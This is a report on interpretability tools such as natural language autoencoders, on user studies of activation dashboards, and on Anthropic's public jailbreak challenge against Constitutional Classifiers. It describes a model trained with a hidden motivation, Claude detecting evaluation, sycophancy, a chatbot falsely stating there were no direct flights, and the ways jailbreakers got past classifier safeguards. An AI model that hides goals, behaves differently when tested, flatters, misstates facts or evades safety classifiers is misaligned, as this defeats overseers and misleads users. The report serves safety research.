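An explanation can score well without being true, or even being in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got readable text by first training the verbalizer to imitate Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalising it for departing from that style. Fluent prose is therefore weak evidence that the NLA has read the activations well.

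The most quantitative evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing game. Researchers gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data that caused it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

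That is good evidence of at least a fourfold advantage on a hard task, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so the result does little to show reliability. Anthropic calls the game a toy and interprets the result cautiously.

Anthropic also used NLAs on real models. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, explanations indicated that Claude detected it was being evaluated on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. A person could check that data without trusting the NLA, so this finding is more convincing than the evaluation percentages.

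### Identifying without explaining

An explanation can pass the round trip for the wrong reason. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activations. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find exactly one book without learning anything about its argument.

Researchers can respond to this objection by intervening in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation in which Claude planned to rhyme on "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered Claude with the difference between the two results, and it ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link between the activations and the choice, but doubt that they justify words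 like "belief". For instance, a state that tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would differ between tests and real conversations, just as a belief about being tested would.

An audit of a released NLA for a much smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, suggests their worry is well founded. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from the NLA's explanations, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the specific claims made a detectable difference. In one control, the test caught only 28% of the cases where a topic was definitely present, though a rough correction for these misses would raise the 2% figure only to about 7%.

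Paraphrasing an explanation barely affected the score, but masking its content words ruined the score. This suggests that the NLA was conveying the gist of the text and filling in details around it. Dingeto found that many of the missing details were largely absent from the activations, so any verbalizer could only have omitted them or guessed.

In a separate test on artificial data, where the correct answer was always known, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used a false word and the reconstructor relied on it to rebuild the activations. An independently trained reconstructor mostly did not rely on the false word. This happened in all five runs of standard training, though with toy models far simpler than Claude.

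More training doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, as standard training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gain unsupported details. The paper proposes a modified training method that preserves the gain in usefulness and limits the unsupported details in three families of open models.

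Anthropic had warned about all this in general terms. In its announcement, it gave an example of an NLA wrongly reporting that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and it recommended reading explanations for their themes. It titled the same announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and described the method as one that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld found press coverage that repeated the reference to thoughts.

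### Claude in the paper, Llama on the page

That announcement linked to Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which offers two open models but not Claude. Each model has an NLA that reads a single layer. The three Anthropic-linked playgrounds differ a good deal in how closely the model visitors can use matches the one behind the main results.

| Playground | Models behind the main results | Models visitors can use |
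|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacobian lens | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Open models up to 70B |

Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep Claude's activations private, and open models let outsiders investigate much further than a hosted Claude would. But using them in place of Claude makes a bad result hard to interpret. If a visitor picks a word in a free chat with Llama and gets an explanation that makes no sense, the fault could lie with the method, this particular trained copy, or the demo.

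The demo is the easiest to rule out. An NLA reads the activations at one word in one layer, and the information may be elsewhere. Reading several neighbouring words takes a minute, and trying the same text on the other model takes another minute. A sensible theme that recurs across them would suggest the first word was an unlucky choice.

Results can also depend on the particular trained copy of an NLA. Each NLA is a pair of large models, and it can be badly trained, or trained on a model too small to have much to explain. A volunteer, Andy Xu, later built one for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme. The verbalizer may have been too weak to describe the plan, or the model may have been too small to make one. Training a second NLA on the same model would help distinguish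 these explanations, since it might reveal a plan the first one missed.

A failure counts against the method itself only if it recurs across models and copies. Invented details now meet that standard reasonably well, but total nonsense does not, because NLAs have also done well on open models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had been further trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, gave the difference to an NLA, and recovered the word in most of the models. This test was harder than what the average visitor tries, and its answer could be checked.

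So one nonsensical explanation is weak evidence against NLAs in general, and even weaker evidence against the Claude results. Likewise, watching Gemma apparently plan a rhyme gives a visitor no new reason to believe the 12–15% figure, which came from a different model, NLA and task.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which reached Neuronpedia in July 2026, gives visitors a list of words instead of a paragraph. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it can answer "eight" without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spiders" near the top of the list at some middle layers.

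To build the lens, researchers measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter those at the last layer, and average the answer over a large collection of texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying the activations by J estimates where they are heading, and the model's ordinary output step then turns the estimate into a score for every word:

scores = W · norm(J h)

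W is the matrix the model already uses to choose its next word, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Because J is an average over unrelated texts, the list favours words that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

A word list can't contain an invented story about a white jacket, but it has other limits. It represents ideas of more than one word poorly, and it may miss anything the model holds in a form that isn't ready for output. Visitors can also swap one concept for another. In an appealing demonstration from Anthropic's research, exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an outsider's account, includes a successful repeat of the spider readout on a small Gemma model. It also reports that across 192 trials of such swaps, Claude gave the intended answer 76 times, or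 101 times at double strength.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They explained that the original average included very noisy measurements from some positions in the texts. Visitors who saw junk words in July may well have been seeing that noise rather than a fault in the model. The improved lens also has a public demo. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, but someone who arrives at the demo through a shared link would have no way to know that.

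### How far Anthropic trusts the tools

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey co-authored the work on the Assistant Axis, NLAs and the J++ lens. The team changed direction partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less dependable way to catch it misbehaving.

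Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. NLAs are one such method, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. But in May Anthropic said they were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. It also tries to confirm their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

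That position is more modest than a visitor would infer from a page that appears to print a model's thoughts on request, but more favourable than the one Anthropic reached on feature steering in October 2024. This is partly because steering has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, whereas an investigator can discard nine bad explanations if the tenth leads to a faulty training file.

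### Presets, warnings and access

Ready-made examples are more defensible in these playgrounds than in an altered chatbot, because a newcomer to the NLA page faces thousands of possible words to inspect and would mostly choose dull ones. The page's presets, which include planning a poem, guessing a secret word and inferring a country, show people where to look. They would be more instructive if one showed the NLA confidently inventing a detail, with the original text beside it, so that visitors could quickly see its main weakness.

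The existing one-line warning that NLAs "can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations" is accurate and prominent, but readers can't tell from it which sentence to doubt. In their launch post, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) went further and made "confabulation" the word of the day. They also asked readers to contribute reliable tests of NLAs that would be hard to game, effectively admitting that they were still looking for such tests when the demo went up.

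At the request of a user, Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia added a small feature that lets visitors edit the model's reply and then read the activations again. Lin and Chanin changed "cat" to "dog" and asked for an explanation of the new word. The feature is more useful than the warning because visitors can check any specific claim this way. If the explanation mentions a Russian speaker, a visitor can remove whatever might suggest one and see whether the claim goes away. If it stays, the NLA was probably guessing.

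A visitor should also ask whether the explanation adds anything to what the model would say if asked directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes this comparison in its tests. One test uses English essays by people from nine native-language groups. The researchers ask the model for the writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question, and give it either the essay or the NLA's explanations of a few activations. The Neuronpedia page could offer a simple version of this comparison by adding a button that asks the model the same question directly.

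Programming access matters more than any of this for finding out how often a tool fails. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 words or word pieces, so a user can collect up to 1,920 readings an hour. A student could choose 300 texts in advance, collect explanations for all of them in an afternoon and count the invented details, including those in the boring cases that nobody would post. With only the web page, the student would get a few dozen examples and be strongly tempted to remember the best ones.

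Anthropic also released its training code and several trained NLAs, and outside researchers soon published work on them. Dingeto's audit needed the verbalizer and the reconstructor themselves, because it involved changing claims and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. Anthropic benefited considerably from this openness, since outsiders found faults in its method, proposed fixes and trained new NLAs. Its own staff would otherwise have had to do some of that work.

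## Controlled studies of what people learn from seeing a chatbot's internal state

A playground such as Neuronpedia can show people a model's activations without making them better at predicting what the model will do. Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab tested whether ordinary users understand a chatbot better when they can see a chart computed from its activations. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people recruited online to each design a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times.

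### Eighty people and a chart of traits

Each participant wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation starts) for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. They then predicted how strongly the chatbot would show eight traits, each paired with an opposite. The traits included empathy, humour, formality, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

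After predicting, 42 participants saw a chart of the chatbot's trait scores, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. The chart was a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for higher scores. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the system prompt at any time.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 trait labels. (The researchers left out "toxic" because none of the chatbots scored above zero on it.) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. They made these predictions before anyone had seen the chart, so the result reflects their unaided judgement and doesn't show whether the chart was useful.

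The figure of 11 also includes some mistakes twice. "Honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of one scale, as are "funny" and "serious", so a person who overestimates one will tend to underestimate the other. People were much better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. Those who predicted more empathy had generally designed a chatbot that was more empathetic by the model's own scores (a correlation of 0.68). Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than people meant.

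Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again, but it had no detectable effect on what they did. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, against 1.58 without it, and the two groups' chatbots had similar scores. People with the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot work reasonably well, or that people need more than one session to learn to use such a chart.

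After chatting, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the others (p = .042). But the chart group had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust after chatting was also the only one of seven questionnaire measures on which the groups differed significantly. Seven independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference about 30% of the time even if the chart had no effect.

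Even if the chart did raise trust, it was not equally accurate for every trait. To check the scores, the researchers had another model write system prompts that called for each trait at five strengths, then measured how much of the variation in the scores those strengths accounted for. This share, R², was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination.

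The chart was least reliable about whether the chatbot would flatter people or make things up, which is probably what someone most needs to know when deciding how far to trust the chatbot. Hovering over a wedge brought up a description and a percentage, but nothing showed how reliable the percentage was.

The chart may still have given some useful warnings. One participant asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, noticed that the chart showed them as low priorities, and then got false information from the chatbot. Karny and colleagues argue that such a chart supports informed consent even when it doesn't give people more control. Their argument would be convincing if trust had risen for chatbots that deserved it and fallen for the others, but the experiment compared only the two groups' average trust.

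### How to compute a trait score and a calibration error

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment with 246 people, reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). It used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a chart that could change during the conversation. It covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romance, sophistication and how robotic the model was.

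They found a direction, v, for each trait with the difference-of-averages method. For empathy, they compared Llama's activations on 40 questions under five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt in a pair told it to respond with compassion, for instance, and the other told it to be detached and focus only on facts. The trait score is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the list of activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts to reply. The score is therefore a forecast of the reply rather than a measurement of it.

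Suppose a model had only two activations, with v = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1). Then a · v is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, ‖v‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, and the score is 10 / 25 = 0.4. The researchers then divided this score by the most extreme score they had seen in simulated conversations designed to bring out the trait. If that was 0.8, the final score would be 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Participants rated each trait from −10 to 10, and the researchers divided those ratings by ten. The calibration error is the typical gap between a person's ratings and the model's scores:

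error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

An invented participant shows how this works.

| Trait | Rating | Score | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Sophistication | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Robotic manner | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Romance | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Toxicity | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

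The squared gaps add up to 1.44 and average 0.24, and the square root of that average is 0.49. Because the gaps are squared, one large mistake raises the error a lot. If this person had rated empathy correctly, the error would have fallen to 0.32.

### No chart, a fixed chart and an updated chart

Everyone in the second experiment had two ten-minute conversations, one with an assistant told to obey the user and one with a bolder chatbot that was willing to play characters. Nobody saw a chart in the first conversation. For the second conversation, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see no chart, 85 to see a fixed chart computed from the system prompt alone, and 80 to see a chart that changed after every message. The changing chart came with a graph of how a trait had moved over the conversation and a label marking the largest change.

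In the first session, talking to the chatbot did not help people judge it. Before chatting, when they had read only the system prompt, their average error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing chatbot. After chatting, it was 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average score over the conversation.

In the second session, people with either kind of chart had lower errors than people without one (d = −0.36, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals). At this effect size, a randomly chosen person with a chart would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the chart made no difference. People with the updated chart had lower errors than people with the fixed one by a similar margin (d = −0.32). Having a chart helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing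 chatbot, whose scores varied more.

The control group is the most relevant one for public chatbots, because a visitor to something like Golden Gate Claude also sees only the conversation. People without a chart became no more accurate, but during the study their rating of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points out of 7, and their trust in it rose by 0.27 points. People with a chart showed no such increase, and Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts limited overconfidence.

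That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The rise in confidence only just reached significance (p = .046), and finding a rise in one group but not in the other is weaker evidence than comparing the two changes directly. The first experiment found no difference in confidence between people with and without a chart.

The two experiments also differed in their results on trust. In the first, people with a chart ended up more trusting, while in the second only people without one became more trusting. One possible reason is that the first group had designed their own chatbots and mostly saw a flattering chart, while the second group used chatbots that someone else had written. If so, a chart's effect on trust depends on whether people like what it shows.

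### Reading the model or reading the chart

The main objection to the second experiment is that it measures accuracy against the same scores that the chart displays. Seeing the chart could therefore improve people's measured accuracy even if those scores are wrong. The rating form appeared in the chat area, so the chart may have been in view while people filled it in. People with the updated chart also reported consulting it more for their ratings than people with the fixed chart did.

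People may also have learned how to use the scale from the charts. A score of 1 meant roughly the most extreme behaviour in the researchers' simulations, which the control group could not have known. Most people might give a friendly chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy, and that rating would produce a large error. Part of the control group's error could therefore come from not knowing the scale, and part of the improvement with charts could come from seeing examples of it.

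Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. Their results partly support this. People who copied the last chart they saw should have matched the final scores especially well, but the updated chart significantly beat the fixed one only when judgments were compared with the average scores. This reply rules out simply copying the last chart, but a person could still estimate the average by eye from a graph of past scores.

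The objection would matter less if the scores were known to match the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers found that the scores closely followed the strength of a trait requested in a system prompt, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of those system prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended strength by about one point out of ten on average. But these checks concern the instructions given to the chatbot, and nobody independently rated the replies that participants received.

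One of the researchers' other tests gives reason to doubt the sycophancy score. Messages designed to make the assistant empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make Llama much more sycophantic or the score failed to detect the change, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which.

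One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting work as an audiobook narrator, and found it "very kind and empathetic". P224 had the updated chart but ignored it, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded". P224 rated its empathy +1, the highest possible, although the empathy score had been negative on every turn, with an average of −0.38.

Karny and colleagues treat this as a mistake by a user who trusted the chatbot's wording, but the score could equally be wrong. The negative end of the empathy scale comes partly from answers Llama gave when told to focus only on facts. A practical answer about audiobook work also focuses on facts, so it might score low on empathy however kind its wording. Two other cases fit this explanation. The empathy score of P146's chatbot fell sharply when the conversation turned to personal finance, and P229's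 chatbot averaged −0.46 over questions about politics and retirement savings.

But P146's response also supports the score. This participant saw only the fixed chart, which showed the chatbot as very slightly empathetic, and still found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". That judgment agreed with the chatbot's scores, which P146 had not seen.

There is also good reason to doubt that people can tell everything about a chatbot from its text. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot and rated the two similarly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. Many noticed a difference in the answers but attributed it to how they had written their prompts. Sycophancy is hard to spot because a flattering answer can look like a correct one. Empathy seems easier to judge from the text, since much of what people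 mean by an empathetic reply is how it reads.

Independent ratings would do much to show what participants learned from the chart. Several people who had not seen the scores could read the conversations and rate the chatbot on the six traits. If participants with a chart came closer to those ratings than participants without one, they had learned something about the chatbot's behaviour, but if they came closer only to the scores, they had just learned to read the chart. The researchers kept the conversations, so they would need new raters but could avoid running another experiment.

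Such ratings could not show whether a score had detected something real that never appeared in the text, which is the main reason to look inside a model. To test that, researchers could ask participants to predict how the chatbot would answer new questions, such as whether it would agree with a false claim if the user insisted on it. They would then compare the predictions with the chatbot's actual answers.

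### A dashboard that users could check

An earlier project gave users a better way to check the readings, because the readings were about the users themselves. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat page with a panel showing the user's age, gender, education and social class as inferred from a Llama 2 model's activations. The team trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the activations from thousands of artificial conversations. Users could also set an attribute by hand, which altered the activations and produced a new answer.

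Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Even a wrong reading could reveal something about the model. The panel classified one man as a woman, and the chatbot was indeed suggesting dresses. Using the controls also exposed behaviour that ordinary chatting would probably have hidden. When he asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set his social class to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In another test, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and stated that there were none.

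Ten participants linked their trust to whether the panel described them accurately. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male trusted the chatbot less afterward, which was justified on this evidence. This small design study did not test understanding against a comparison group, and most participants were students or researchers. Still, unlike the MIT charts, the controls let people change one reading and see whether the answer changed with it.

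### Experts and plausible charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that people with technical training can also trust a chart too much. The participants were data scientists using two popular tools that show how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction.

The researchers planted faults in a set of census data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. For one fault, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the chart showed a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned it. Another said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

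The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, this group had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% of participants could accurately describe what the axis marked "score" meant.

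Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. One said that a tool "must be doing something right" because it was publicly available. People may well make the same assumption about an interactive release, since a laboratory that puts a technique on a public page can seem to be vouching for it. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

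A follow-up, Kaur et al. (2024), cites several other studies in which practitioners or members of the public misused or over-trusted tools of this kind. Those tools explain predictions made from tables of data. A chatbot's trait chart is easier to understand, so the figures may not apply to it, but that could also make it easier to accept without question.

### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists call part of the problem the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they know how a zip works, for example, until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result with AI by Chromik and others. Participants felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

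Hong and Roth (2026) tested people's predictions directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with a more encouraging result. Participants read a yes-or-no question and a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car.

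The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, although the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the question. This test avoids the problem with the MIT experiments because it compared predictions with the model's real answer. But the explanations were text written by the model, not readings of its activations.

Many studies measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written explanations to charts raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26. Without a prediction test like Hong and Roth's, we can't know from those ratings whether anyone understood the charts better.

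Interaction doesn't seem to guarantee better understanding. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared people who could discuss a model's explanations with a chatbot to people who had a fixed set of questions and answers. The chatbot group got 50% of questions about the model right and caught 34% of the model's errors, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with around 40 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

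In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people learned more about a model when they saw the range of values that would have changed its decision than when they saw no explanation. Showing a single such value had no significant effect. A range plausibly helps because it shows where the model's behaviour changes, which people have to guess from a single example. But participants still had trouble reproducing the model's decisions by themselves.

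### From the laboratory to a public page

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a playground. Its tool shows which words a model's activations resemble at each layer and lets people drag activations from one sentence into another. For example, dragging activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can change the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

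An experiment with 61 non-experts compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an established teaching site. The results of a knowledge test were inconclusive. People may still have learned from PatchLens, because it was compared with a site that an earlier study had found taught people more than blog posts or videos did. The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 people who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer.

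Writing their own prompts helps people, but they may not know what to conclude from the results. Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used a related technique to explore a model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student tested whether the model associated jobs with gender, using a prompt that paired words such as "king" and "queen" and ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" high as the counterpart, but the student was still "not sure how" to "use this to draw firm conclusions". A visitor to a public playground who finds one striking example has the same difficulty.

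Nobody appears to have tested visitors to a public release before and after they used it. Even for steering, *From Attribution to Action* (2026) found only two earlier studies that measured effects on users. In one, 12 people answered questions mainly about a tool's usability, and in the other, 190 people judged how emotional and comprehensible steered text was. Neither study measured whether people could judge how reliable steering is.

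The laboratory results apply only partly to public releases. The MIT participants were paid, had instructions for reading the chart, and knew they were supposed to form an impression of the chatbot's personality. Most visitors to a public page lack that payment and guidance, so they would probably learn less from the same chart. But some visitors are enthusiasts who will spend hours on the page, and Golden Gate Claude's fixation was far easier to notice than a small change in empathy.

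The experiments also tested what people learn about a particular chatbot, but judging a technique requires knowing how accurate it is. Learning that a chatbot is sycophantic doesn't tell anyone how often the method that produced the chart gets sycophancy wrong. The finding about the control group probably applies best to visitors to an altered chatbot, because they also chat without any feedback and have little chance to discover that their predictions are wrong.

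The organiser of a public page could test this by asking visitors to predict the model's answers to a few new questions, showing the chart or slider to a random half of the visitors, and then asking everyone for more predictions. Many people would leave before the end, so the organiser would have to report how many dropped out of each group. But with about 1,600 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect less than a third the size of the one in the MIT experiment, and a popular demo could attract that many people in a day.

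## Anthropic's public challenge to jailbreak its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 drew 13,960 people in a week, far more than any of these experiments, but it tested the model instead of the visitors. People tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a new safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Attackers whom Anthropic had invited to an earlier test found no universal jailbreak, but participants in the public challenge found one.

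### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get round that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second defence made of two more models. The input classifier checks what the user sends, the output classifier checks the answer while Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange.

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and restricted content. The chemical-weapons version, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without refusal training writes large numbers of permitted and restricted questions and answers. The researchers translate and reword these, recast some in the style of known jailbreaks, add harmless queries from contractors, and train the classifiers on the result.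 When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier has the harder job, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is finished. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After each token t, the classifier estimates pₜ, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training keeps this sum small (along with a term that preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text):

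−Σₜ [ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

The sum grows fastest when the classifier is confident and wrong. In use, the system cuts an answer off at the first token where pₜ passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The system cuts the answer off at the third token, even though the estimate would have dropped at the fourth. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring each estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far.

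Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers. A classifier that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a record of resisting attacks means little without the false alarm rate.

### The test before the challenge

The first human test ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find security flaws). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet deployed. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

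Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer to the same question, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

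In its announcement, Anthropic put the effort at over 3,000 hours, close to the bottom of the researchers' 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours. They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it, so the lower figure was reasonable to publicise.

The prototype was also unusable because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. They did not count it, which is fair for judging the classifiers, though an attacker wouldn't have cared which component failed.

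There is better evidence that the classifiers themselves were blocking attacks. The researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' queries against different versions of the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its usual refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

Anthropic then built a version that was cheaper to run and had fewer false alarms. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic than the unguarded model did, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Part of the drop in refusals from the prototype's 44% to 0.38% came from covering only chemical weapons. With the prototype's full range of subjects, the improved method refused about 1.74%.

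Anthropic described the new version as similarly robust, based on automated tests. Those tests included kinds of attack that were absent from the classifiers' training, but the machine-generated attacks could not adapt after a refusal. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounty participants had never targeted the new version. The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, so it almost certainly used this version or something close to it, and it tested whether the classifiers could withstand people who changed their approach after a refusal.

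### Seven days in February

The challenge opened on 3 February 2025, the day Anthropic announced the research. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question, and got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough. On the first day, VentureBeat reported that a bug in the page let people advance without jailbreaking anything. Anthropic had not yet offered a prize, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a user who complained that the community was doing the company's work "with no reward".

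On 5 February, the third day of the challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

Anthropic later added the results to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which says that one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's jailbreak was borderline because it involved feeding in parts of one answer and making substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question but used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

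| | Invited test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 13,960, of whom 339 passed level one |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader on each level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 for the 339; over 10,000 for everyone |
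| Universal jailbreaks | None counted | One |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

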